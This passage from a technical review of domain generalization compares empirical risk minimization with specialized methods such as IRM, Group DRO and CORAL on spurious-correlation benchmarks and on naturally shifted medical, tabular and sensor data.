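| PACS, large CLIP network | Description of the style | 98.6 | 98.6 |

IRM, CORAL and Group DRO scored 48 to 49 percent on the annotator task. They use the domain labels only in training, so they can't adjust to a particular annotator either.

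The 41-point gain is surprising because it implies that a demographic profile almost determines how someone will rate a sentence. The profile has twelve fields, including income, politics and region, so it may identify a person nearly uniquely. If many of the test annotators also labelled training sentences, the model could have learned their individual habits, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it predicts new annotators' ratings.

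The Amazon result is better evidence about new domains because all the reviewers in its test set were new. The gain was only 1.2 points, with an uncertainty of 1.1 on the pooled score, but it is probably real, since the metadata also helped by 0.2 to 1.1 points in smaller experiments with frozen features. The Amazon test does use unlabelled text from each new reviewer, which the strictest form of domain generalization would not allow.

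Zhu and colleagues included PACS as a case without posterior drift, where any gain from metadata should come from the model's limited flexibility and shrink in larger models. The CLIP results fit this prediction, but with DINOv3 the medium network gained more than the small one. In several cases, the PACS gains also matched or exceeded the gain on Amazon reviews. A gain of a point or two from metadata therefore isn't enough to show that the label rule varies by domain.

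### Why ERM uses spurious features in easy tasks

ERM can rely on a spurious feature even when the model can represent a perfect rule. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied deliberately easy tasks. In a camera-trap analogy, the animal's shape fully determines the label, and the mix of shapes is the same in every domain. The background takes only two values and is independent of shape within each class. The model receives shape and background as separate inputs.

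In the simplest such task, shape and background are each a single number, +1 or −1. Shape always matches the label, and background matches it in a fraction p of the training pictures. The maximum-margin classifier, which separates the classes by the widest possible gap, ignores the background even at p = 0.99. A linear classifier approaches this solution after very long training, so ERM might eventually learn to ignore the background too.

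This expectation fails on real images because a linear classifier needs larger weights to fit more of them. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this growth on handwritten digits and small photographs. Let W_all be the size of the weights needed to classify every training picture by shape, and W_min the size needed for only the minority whose background doesn't match. The classifier can use the background for the majority and shape weights of about W_min for the rest. When W_min is much smaller than W_all, this takes smaller weights overall than using shape alone, so the maximum-margin classifier, which is the one with the smallest weights, uses the background.

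With a background coded as ±1, its weight w lies between

1 − 2√(W_min / W_all) and W_all / W_min − 1.

If W_min is 4 percent of W_all, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers a picture's score by at least 1.2, which is more than the training margin of 1, so the classifier misclassifies the pictures nearest the boundary. If the background is uncorrelated with the label, W_min is about as large as W_all and w is close to zero.

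Stopping training after a finite time causes a separate problem. The first updates increase the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when the background matches in 90 percent of the pictures. Later updates would undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls. The background's influence relative to shape declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving that influence requires squaring t, for instance from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

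To test this second effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority by ten to one. Copying leaves the margins unchanged, which rules out the first explanation. The networks still relied more on the planted feature than networks trained on balanced data did.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that ERM's good results in DomainBed don't show that it avoids these failures, and may only mean that nobody has yet found a substantially better method. Their theorems cover linear classifiers, and their neural network experiments used artificially altered images.

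### When wrong labels favour specialized methods

Wrong labels can make the problem worse. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) analyses a linear model with enough spare inputs to memorize individual training examples. The model can reach zero training error by learning shape and memorizing the wrongly labelled pictures, or by learning the background and memorizing every picture whose label doesn't match its background.

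If the background matches the true species in 900 of 1,000 pictures and every label is correct, a model that uses shape has no exceptions to memorize, while one that uses the background has 100. If a random 25 percent of the labels are wrong, the shape model has 250 exceptions and the background model has 300, so the difference falls from 100 to 50. In general, the background model has n(1 − p)(1 − 2r) more exceptions to memorize, where n is the number of pictures, p is the share whose background matches the true species, and r is the share of wrong labels.

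Gradient descent tends to find the solution with smaller weights. The model will therefore rely on the background if using it instead of shape reduces the weights by more than memorizing the extra examples increases them. More wrong labels and a stronger correlation between background and label both make this more likely, while more data makes it less likely.

IRM and VREx resist memorization. For a single example with label y (0 or 1), score φ and predicted probability σ(φ), Qiao and Low show that IRM multiplies the ordinary gradient by

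1 + 2λφ[σ(φ) + φσ(φ)(1 − σ(φ)) − y].

For y = 1 and λ = 100, this factor is negative when the predicted probability is between just over 50 percent and about 78 percent. In that range, training pushes the prediction back down, which makes it hard for the model to become confident about an isolated wrong label. Above 78 percent the factor is positive again, so the penalty makes memorization harder but not impossible.

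On Colored MNIST, IRM and VREx outperformed ERM by more as the share of wrong labels increased. This advantage did not carry over reliably to photographs. Qiao and Low tested two versions each of Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, and CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair. With 10 percent wrong labels, IRM had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 3.8 points. VREx had higher accuracy than ERM on two datasets, by 2.0 and 4.5 points, and lower accuracy on the other two, by 2.2 and 2.9 points. These results used oracle selection, which should have helped the specialized methods.

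On PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and the camera-trap images, the two methods rarely matched ERM, and Mixup did best. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorize less. The training domains may also have been too similar. In one version of each bird and hair dataset, the strength of the spurious correlation differed between domains by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 10 in Colored MNIST.

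### Which assumptions the training data can test

| Result | Main assumptions | Can training data test them? |
|---|---|---|
| Domain information doesn't lower the best possible error | The same best answer in every domain, and a flexible model | Partly, by adding domain information and checking whether accuracy improves |
| Min-max training works in most new domains | One acceptable rule for all domains, and domains drawn at random from one population | The existence of a rule for the training domains, yes. The random draw depends on how people chose the sites |
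| Linear IRM finds the ideal classifier | More training domains than spurious features | No, because nobody can count the spurious features from the data alone |
| No method guarantees lower regret than ERM | A strongly convex loss, and future domains that are mixtures of known ones | The loss is known in advance. The mixture assumption needs data from the new domain |
| Domain-informed ERM beats pooled ERM | A label rule that varies with known metadata | Yes for the training domains, if there are enough of them |
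| ERM uses spurious features in easy tasks | Fully predictive invariant features, and a spurious correlation in training | Only if the experimenter knows which feature is spurious |
| Wrong labels push ERM towards spurious features | Random labelling errors, and a spurious feature that is simpler to use than the invariant ones | Relabelling a sample reveals the error rate. The rest requires knowing which feature is spurious |

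An ecologist can do some of these checks with little effort. One is to train two classifiers, one with the camera's identity as an input and one without, and compare them on held-out pictures from the same cameras. This gives some evidence of whether the label rule varies among those cameras. Another is to leave each camera out of training in turn and test on the omitted camera, which shows how much the error varies from site to site.

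More pictures from the same cameras can't identify the spurious features. In the brightness and greenness example, even unlimited pictures from cameras A and B can't show whether the sum of the two still predicts the animal at camera C or the relation reverses there. To find out, the ecologist needs pictures from a camera where the relation changes, or outside knowledge that brightness and greenness describe the background and not the animal.

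## Constructed tests in which standard training fails

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a spurious feature by adding one to the data. They pick a feature that has nothing to do with the task, correlate it with the label in the training data, and weaken or reverse the correlation in the test data. If accuracy then collapses, the model's reliance on that feature is almost certainly the cause.

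### Colored MNIST

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the paper that proposed IRM, also introduced the best-known test of this kind. Colored MNIST takes grey handwritten digits and builds each domain in three steps:

1. Give each picture a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip a random 25 percent of these labels. The digit's shape then predicts the final label 75 percent of the time.
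3. Colour each digit red or green, so that the colour matches the final label in 90 percent of cases in one training domain, 80 percent in the other and 10 percent in the test domain.

A classifier that uses only colour is 85 percent accurate on the pooled training domains but 10 percent accurate at test, while one that uses only shape is 75 percent accurate in every domain. Combining the two doesn't improve training accuracy. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21 percent of the training pictures, and the reverse holds in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11 percent, so the best rule for the pooled data follows colour whenever the two disagree. ERM therefore fails here even with unlimited data, because it minimises average training error and the colour rule has the lowest.

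| Model | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey pictures | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75 | 75 |

ERM's training accuracy was above 85 percent, the most that any rule based on shape and colour can reach, so the network had probably memorized some individual digits. IRM closed about nine tenths of the gap between ordinary ERM and ERM on grey pictures. It used information about which domain each picture came from, without any indication that colour was the problem.

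Pooled validation also favours the colour rule, which scores 85 percent on held-out digits from the training domains, while the shape rule scores 75. A larger validation set would only make this wrong choice more certain. This is why IRM did no better than ERM on Colored MNIST in DomainBed until the settings were chosen with the oracle. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original IRM settings came from a search over 50 trials, which produced a penalty weight of about 91,000. That search probably didn't rank trials by accuracy on the training domains, because such a ranking would be unlikely to select a model that scores 70.8 percent there.

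Model selection can be improved without test data. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to extract features that, together with the label, reveal a picture's domain. In Colored MNIST, only the link between colour and label differs between domains, so these features should capture colour. For each validation picture, the method then adds the picture with the most similar features and the opposite label. Colour no longer predicts the label in this balanced set, so the colour rule scores 50 percent, while the shape rule still scores 75. When the training batches were balanced the same way, ordinary ERM averaged 71.2 percent over the three domains and reached 69.7 in the reversed one.

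This works because the domains in Colored MNIST differ, by design, in only one respect. Camera traps differ in many ways, including the size of the animals in the frame, and balancing away everything that identifies a camera could also remove useful evidence.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) also replaces validation accuracy, but with a measure of statistical independence between two sets of learned features. The two versions of its method scored 50.6 and 53.0 percent in the reversed domain, where ERM and IRM scored 10.0. However, they scored only 55 to 60 percent in the other two domains. Random guessing scores 50 in all three, which means much of their stability across domains came from learning little.

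### Dogs against the wrong background

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses realistic pictures with spurious backgrounds instead of coloured digits. The pictures were made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The collection has 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of landscape. A captioning model filtered out pictures with no recognizable dog.

One of the two types of test uses a one-to-one correlation, in which each breed has its own background. In the easy version, 97 percent of the bulldogs in one training domain and 87 percent in the other are in a desert, and labradors appear on dirt in the same proportions. The remaining pictures of every breed have a beach background. At test, all the bulldogs are on dirt and all the labradors are in a desert.

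In a many-to-many correlation, two breeds share two backgrounds. In training, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt and in the jungle, and labradors and corgis appear on snow and on the beach. At test, the two pairs swap backgrounds. The training background always narrows the four breeds to two, so a classifier can fit every training picture without learning to tell a bulldog from a labrador by the dog itself. In the one-to-one tests, by contrast, about 8 percent of the pictures are beach pictures, where the background doesn't help identify the breed.

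Each type has an easy, a medium and a hard version. The table shows the average test accuracies. CausIRL, like CORAL, penalizes differences between the domains' feature distributions. MMD-AAE combines such a penalty with an adversarial autoencoder.

| Method | One-to-one, ResNet-50 | Many-to-many, ResNet-50 | All six, ResNet-50 | All six, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.1 | 65.2 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
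| Group DRO | 77.8 | 67.3 | 72.6 | 63.5 |
| IRM | 75.6 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 60.6 |
| CORAL | 83.5 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 70.8 |
| CausIRL | 82.8 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| MMD-AAE | 75.6 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 71.9 |

Lynch and colleagues report that ERM was the worst method, 7.3 points below the best. This is true of the ResNet-50 results, in which CORAL has the highest published average. (CausIRL's six scores average 77.7 percent, not the published 77.2, which would make the gap 7.5 points.) ERM's last place means little, since MMD-AAE was only 0.04 points ahead and IRM was the worst method with ResNet-18. But CORAL and CausIRL beat ERM by 7 to 8 points with both networks. CORAL also had the highest average in DomainBed, but its lead there was too small to be sure of.

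The tuning followed a modified version of DomainBed's procedure, with pooled validation as the selection rule. ERM got 20 random trials for the learning rate and weight decay, and each other method got 10 more for its own settings. Lynch and colleagues tuned on only two of the six versions and reused the settings on the other four. On the two tuned versions, CORAL led ERM by an average of 10.7 points with ResNet-50 and 10.6 with ResNet-18. On the other four, its average lead was 5.6 points with ResNet-50 and 6.2 with ResNet-18, though ERM was ahead on one of them with ResNet-50, by 83.8 percent to 81.3. Without tuning for the exact problem, CORAL's gain over ERM is probably about 6 points.

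The choice of backgrounds may also have put ERM at a disadvantage. Lynch and colleagues tried 20 random combinations for each type of correlation and used ERM's accuracy to choose the final versions. If some combinations were hard for ERM in particular, this procedure would tend to select them as the hard versions.

The networks are old by now, so the size of ERM's deficit could be quite different with a current backbone. But a stronger network does not automatically solve the problem. A vision transformer trained with ERM averaged only 59.4 percent, less than the small ResNet-18. Li, Wu and colleagues also concluded in 2022 that large pretrained models cope better with changes of style than with changes in spurious correlations.

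### Waterbirds, CelebA and Group DRO

In two other popular tests, the spurious feature is known for each training picture. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 percent of the landbirds are on land. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. A classifier that looks only at the background gets 95 percent of the training pictures right but every waterbird on land wrong.

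CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognize blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. This correlation was already in the pictures, but researchers chose to pair hair colour with gender from among the annotated traits.

Average accuracy hides the failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy. With standard settings, ERM got 97.3 percent of Waterbirds right on average but only 60.0 percent in its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues applied Group DRO to these groups instead of to domains and found that its benefit depends heavily on regularization:

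| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Stopping after one pass over the data | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With standard regularization, a large network fits every training picture, so the training loss is close to zero in all groups. That leaves Group DRO no high group loss to reduce, and the rare group does badly at test only because the network memorized its few examples. With strong regularization, the network can't fit every picture. ERM then lowers the average loss at the expense of the rare group, while Group DRO improves the rare group at the expense of some accuracy on the others. Sagawa and colleagues say that Group DRO performs much like ERM without strong regularization, but on Waterbirds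 it was already 17 points better under standard regularization.

They also added a term C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, because accuracy drops more from training to test in small groups. With C = 2, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training continues until the small group's loss is well below the large group's. Combined with the strong weight penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 percent.

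ERM does worst in the lower rows of the table, because the strong regularization that helps Group DRO harms ERM. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also chose the regularization for each method separately, which raised ERM to 63.7 percent on Waterbirds and 47.8 percent on CelebA. These figures became widely cited as measures of how badly standard training fails.

### A wider search for the baseline

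Two years later, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method and repeated each combination five times (*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, 2021). The next table compares worst-group accuracy in the two studies. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious feature is a negation word such as "never".

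| Dataset | ERM, Sagawa | Group DRO, Sagawa | ERM, Idrissi | Group DRO, Idrissi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 91.4 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 88.9 | 79.7 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 77.7 | 67.6 | 78.0 |

Group DRO's lead over standard training shrank from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. Both studies used similar pretrained networks and chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. But Sagawa and colleagues tried only three penalty strengths with a fixed batch size, while Idrissi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size. The two implementations may differ in other ways, but most of the original gap seems to have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

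Part of the narrower gap on Waterbirds comes from Group DRO scoring 4 points lower than before. This may be because the search ranges that Idrissi and colleagues list do not include the correction for group size. On MultiNLI, Group DRO's lead over standard training stayed at about 10 points, so tuning does not explain all of its advantage.

### Balancing the data

If a spurious correlation comes from groups of unequal size, the simplest remedy is to balance them. Idrissi and colleagues tested two ways to do this. Subsampling discards pictures until every group is as small as the smallest, and reweighting draws from each group equally often. Both can also balance classes instead of groups, which requires no group labels. JTT (Just Train Twice) is a specialized method that trains a first network briefly, treats its mistakes as the rare cases, and repeats them in a second network's training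 data.

The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the three datasets above and CivilComments, a collection of online comments to classify as toxic or not. The last two columns differ in whether the experimenter chose the settings by worst-group or average validation accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen without |
|---|---|---|---|
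| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

On Waterbirds, subsampling the groups leaves only 224 (4 × 56) of the 4,795 training images, yet it reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1 percent, against 87.1 for Group DRO trained on all of them. Group DRO has a higher average across the four datasets only because of MultiNLI; on the other three, it averages 81.3 percent and group subsampling averages 82.2. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because negation words help with only a small share of its sentences.

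ERM and JTT both relied on group labels here for choosing the settings, although papers often list them as methods that don't use group labels. In the table, ERM scored 73.5 percent with group labels only in the validation data, while Group DRO scored 65.6 percent with group labels only in the training data. Comparing two methods when only one has group labels in its validation data would mostly measure the value of the labels.

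The Waterbirds validation data is also unusually helpful because Sagawa and colleagues spread each type of bird equally over both backgrounds. They warn that a real validation set would be as skewed as the training data. A skewed set of the same size would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single picture would change worst-group accuracy by 7 points.

Balancing also needs examples that break the correlation. The many-to-many tests in Spawrious have none, because no training picture shows a bulldog against a background used for labradors. In the one-to-one tests, the classes are already equal in size, so balancing them would change nothing, but giving more weight to the beach pictures could weaken the correlation.

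### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ERM's features are often good enough and that only the final weights are wrong. Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds has one feature for the bird and one for the background. ERM puts a large weight on the background because it predicts the label correctly in 95 percent of the training pictures. Deep feature reweighting keeps the features fixed and fits a new last layer by logistic regression to a small set of pictures in which each combination of bird and background is equally common. The background no longer predicts the label there, so its weight falls towards zero. Kirichenko and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on the popular benchmarks. For large networks trained on ImageNet, refitting the last layer took minutes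 on one graphics card and reduced reliance on backgrounds and texture.

This fits the evidence from few-shot learning, where a new output layer on frozen features did surprisingly well. But refitting the last layer can't recover information that earlier layers have lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard useful attributes before the last layer. Selecting features from all layers for the new classifier significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

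Deep feature reweighting needs far fewer group labels than Group DRO, which uses them for every training image. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that it still needs a balanced set. It trains on that set, whereas tuned ERM would use the same images only to choose settings. For a fair comparison, ERM would have to train on them too.

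### Who chooses the failure

These tests disprove any general claim that specialized methods can't beat ERM. But their designers built them to make ERM fail, and small changes to the design can remove that failure. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a version of Colored MNIST with the same 90, 80 and 10 percent colour correlations but no wrong labels. A rule based on shape could then score 100 percent in training, compared with 85 percent for one based on colour, so ERM's objective would favour shape. In another version, from *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two colours, and IRM did no better than ERM with either of two ways of dividing the data into domains.

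Rearranging an ordinary benchmark can also make ERM fail. Salaudeen and Koyejo turned PACS into a task of distinguishing animals, such as elephants and horses, from "urban" things, such as houses and guitars. In one domain, the urban pictures were cartoons and the animal pictures were paintings. A second domain reversed this, and a third contained the ordinary photographs. ERM scored 31.2 and 42.8 percent when tested on the two rearranged domains, which is worse than chance. When it was tested on the photographs, the opposite correlations cancelled out in the pooled training data, and it scored 97.6 percent. The better version of Salaudeen and Koyejo's own method scored 62 to 65 percent in all three cases. It did better than ERM on the rearranged domains but more than 30 points worse on the photographs, even though they had searched over its settings and left ERM at the defaults.

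Most of the remedies also assume that someone has already identified the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO with imperfect knowledge of that feature on CelebA. They replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups fell from 86.7 to 78.9 percent, still far above the 37.8 percent that ERM reached with the same strong penalty. Approximate knowledge of the spurious feature can therefore be enough, although lipstick is a very good proxy for gender.

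An ecologist could build a similar test by pasting cut-out animals onto backgrounds from other cameras. If accuracy fell sharply, the ecologist would know that the classifier relies on the background. A good score would rule out that failure, but not reliance on factors nobody had thought to vary, such as the time of day or the height of the camera.

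## Evidence from hospitals, sensors and other naturally shifted data

Benchmarks built from real domains give a better idea of how often spurious features do harm than constructed tests do, although researchers still choose which domains to include.

### Ten datasets chosen for their gaps

The domains in *WILDS* are real hospitals, cameras, regions, users and software projects. The benchmark includes only datasets on which ERM did much worse under the shift. It leaves out Yelp reviews from new users and street scenes from new places, which were also tested, because the shift caused no appreciable drop in performance. In records of police stops in New York, accuracy differed widely between racial groups and places, but training a model specifically on the worst-served groups didn't help, so noisier data was a likelier cause than the shift. Because of this selection, results on *WILDS* describe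 natural shifts that lower performance and can't be used to estimate how common such shifts are.

The table gives results for four of the ten datasets. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into one score per species, then averages those scores.

| Data and measure | ERM, familiar data | ERM, shifted data | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
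| Tumours in tissue slides, accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Land use in satellite images, accuracy in worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic online comments, accuracy in worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The meaning of "familiar" varies by row. For the camera traps and tissue slides, it means new pictures from the training cameras and hospitals, so part of the drop could be because the new sites are harder. The satellite comparison rules out that explanation for its own drop, because a second model was trained on a mixture that included data from the test period, and both models were tested on images from that period. For the comments, the familiar score is the average over all comments, and the shifted score is for the demographic group where the model did worst.

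Across all ten datasets, specialized methods beat ERM in only 4 of 28 comparisons. Three of those wins were on the comments, and the fourth was CORAL's 1.8-point lead on the camera traps. On the tissue slides, repeated runs of the same method varied by 6 to 8 points, so the ranking of methods there is uncertain. IRM's 16-point deficit on the camera traps is too large to attribute to variation of that size.

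The comments differ from the other nine datasets because every test group also appears in training, only less often. Group DRO gives such a group more weight. CORAL and IRM gained for a similar reason, because the *WILDS* implementation sampled the rare groups more often for them. An experimenter could do the same for ERM. The gap also narrowed with a wider search. The averages in Idrissi and colleagues' later re-run imply about 61 percent for ERM and 70 for Group DRO on these comments, a lead of 9 points instead of 14, though the two studies may not have grouped the comments identically.

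*WILDS* chooses settings on domains separate from those used for training and testing. This worked at least as well as choosing them on the training domains, whereas in DomainBed, holding out a domain for validation lowered ERM's accuracy. The number of domains may explain the difference, because *WILDS* has 323 cameras, each treated as a domain, and DomainBed has four.

### Intensive care records and chest X-rays

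In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ERM with seven specialized methods on medical data. They tried ten random combinations of settings per method and repeated the search five times. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher risk score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

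One task was to predict from the first 48 hours of data whether an intensive care patient would die in hospital. The models were trained on patients from the American Midwest, West and Northeast and tested on patients from the South. Standard training (ERM) scored 0.879, while a model trained only on southern patients scored 0.852. The change of region did not lower performance, so there was no loss for a specialized method to recover.

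The X-rays did show a real shift. The training and validation collections came from the United States, and the test collection came from a hospital abroad. On eight conditions combined, ERM scored 0.862, a model trained at the test hospital scored 0.894, and no specialized method exceeded 0.857. On pneumonia alone, CORAL beat ERM by 0.756 to 0.718, and it also led when settings were chosen on the validation collection. The lead is uncertain because ERM's score varied by 0.053 between repetitions, though CORAL's varied by only 0.007.

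Zhang and colleagues then added a misleading feature to the intensive care records, a copy of the outcome that was wrong for some patients. In the strongest version, it was wrong for 0, 10 and 20 percent of patients in the three training regions and for 90 percent in the South. A second way to choose settings was to use a validation group of hospitals, where the feature was wrong half the time and so carried no information.

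| Clue wrong in training, on average | Settings chosen on | ERM | Best specialized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Training regions | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) |
| 10% | Validation hospitals | 0.678 | 0.733 (IRM) |
| 30% | Training regions | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) |
| 30% | Validation hospitals | 0.697 | 0.757 (IGA) |
| 50% | Training regions | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) |
| 50% | Validation hospitals | 0.865 | 0.868 (IRM) |

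Zhang and colleagues conclude that specialized methods help only when the spurious correlation is extreme, and still perform poorly then. With settings chosen on the training regions, the best score under the strongest spurious clue was 0.400, worse than guessing and less than half of ERM's score without the clue. The selection rule mattered far more than the method. Choosing settings at hospitals where the clue was useless raised ERM's score by 0.373, and replacing ERM with the best specialized method added another 0.055. IGA, which is designed to align the training gradients across regions, was less affected by the clue than most methods but was among the worst on the unaltered X-rays.

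In another experiment, they discarded patients selectively so that, among those remaining, 60 to 80 percent of men and 5 to 15 percent of women died in the training regions, compared with 10 percent of men and 50 percent of women in the South. ERM scored 0.652 with the patient's gender as an input and 0.766 without it. The best specialized method with access to gender reached 0.657, so deleting the gender column by hand helped far more than any of the seven methods. On the X-rays, withholding gender made no clear difference, perhaps because the models could infer it from the image. None of the methods treated men and women more equally than ERM while matching its overall performance.

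### Tables of survey, bank and hospital data

Much of the data that banks, hospitals and governments use is in tables, where neural networks have no clear advantage. The usual baseline for such data is gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. They gave each method 100 tuning trials and chose among the trials using only data from the training domains.

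The tuned trees lost 1.3 points when predicting incomes in a new part of the country and 34.5 points when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer the next question correctly. Like *WILDS*, the benchmark included only tasks with a clear drop. No method consistently beat the trees.

Several specialized methods had a smaller gap in accuracy between familiar and shifted data, but mainly because they did worse on the familiar data. The size of the gap alone is therefore a poor measure of robustness. If one model's accuracy falls from 85 to 80 percent and another's falls from 81 to 79, the second has the smaller gap but is less accurate on both kinds of data.

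Gardner and colleagues used the specialized objectives to train simple neural networks, so comparing these with tree models mixes the effect of the objective with that of the model. They also trained the same kind of network with ERM, which gives a cleaner comparison. When they tried a few specialized objectives with stronger networks, the results didn't change much. Most of the specialized objectives need more than one training domain, which only 10 of the 15 tasks have.

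The best predictor of a large drop was a change in the proportion of positive answers, with a correlation of 0.71. Methods designed for this kind of change did not close the gap and often lowered accuracy on both the original and the shifted data.

### Recognizing activities from a phone

The largest of these studies, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (September 2026), reports 410,400 training runs. In each run, a network learns to identify what someone is doing, such as walking, sitting or climbing stairs, from three seconds of motion data. The study crosses four networks with 13 training objectives, five ways of setting the initial weights and four versions of each network's architecture.

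The cross-dataset test uses six collections of recordings and holds out each in turn. The collections differ in their participants, phones and recording procedures, and in whether people carried the phone at the waist, on the thigh or in a pocket. All six were converted to the same units and sampling rate, so trivial differences in format can't explain the results. The cross-position test keeps the people, phone and procedure the same and holds out one of four body positions: shin, thigh, upper arm or waist.

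Generalizing across positions was much harder, with plain ERM averaging 47.5 percent compared with 67.7 percent across datasets. A simple classifier could also tell two positions apart more easily than two collections recorded at the same position. On a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1, the separation averaged 0.91 when only the position changed and 0.78 when only the collection changed.

No alternative objective significantly beat ERM in either test. In the test across datasets, ERM++ came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points, and several other objectives did significantly worse than ERM. These comparisons used the settings that did best on held-out people from the training domains. Averaged over every setting in the search, VREx fell 7 points below ERM across datasets, so it is a risky choice for someone who can't do much tuning.

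Other parts of the training procedure had larger effects. TF-C, which pretrains on unlabelled recordings from the training domains by matching each signal's shape over time to its frequencies, added a significant 1.9 points across positions. DDG, which changes the network to build new filters for each input from a set of learned templates, added a significant 1.4 points across datasets. DDG and ERM++ together added a significant 2.9 points. The table shows how much that gain varied between networks. The approximate figures are calculated from the published averages.

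| Network, cross-dataset test | Plain ERM | ERM++ | DDG | ERM++ with DDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-PFF | 68.2 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| IMU-Transformer | 63.0 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 72.5 |
| TS2Vec | 68.7 | 70.7 | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| ResNet-SE-5 | 70.8 | about 70 | 69.5 | about 69 |

Most of the gain came from the transformer, which had the weakest baseline. On the other three networks, the combination added only about 0.6 points on average. Switching from the transformer to ResNet-SE-5 and keeping plain ERM would have added almost 8 points.

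The best result across positions was 52.5 percent, 4.9 points above plain ERM, and combined ERM++ and DDG with a different kind of pretraining. The study ranked its 260 combinations of objective, initial weights and architecture by accuracy on the test domains. Tuning within each combination was fair, but choosing the winner required test labels, so the winning margins are somewhat inflated. The general pattern is more reliable, because all ten of the best combinations across datasets included DDG. The best combination across datasets also used neither domain labels nor a special loss, so it is more an improved version of standard training than an alternative to it.

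Choosing when to stop training remained a problem. For the best combinations that changed all three parts, checkpoints chosen on the training domains beat plain ERM by 2.3 points across datasets and 2.0 across positions. Choosing each run's best checkpoint by test accuracy would have raised those gains to 4.3 and 7.6 points, though some of the difference is luck in picking among a hundred checkpoints.

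### Accuracy on the line

Gardner and colleagues also found that accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on shifted data, with a correlation of 0.81 over all tasks and methods. They compare this with earlier findings for images by Miller, Taori and colleagues in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). When many models are plotted by their accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data, the points lie close to a rising line. Every model may lose accuracy under the shift, but their ranking hardly changes. The way to improve accuracy on shifted data is then to improve it on familiar data, which is what ERM is designed to do.

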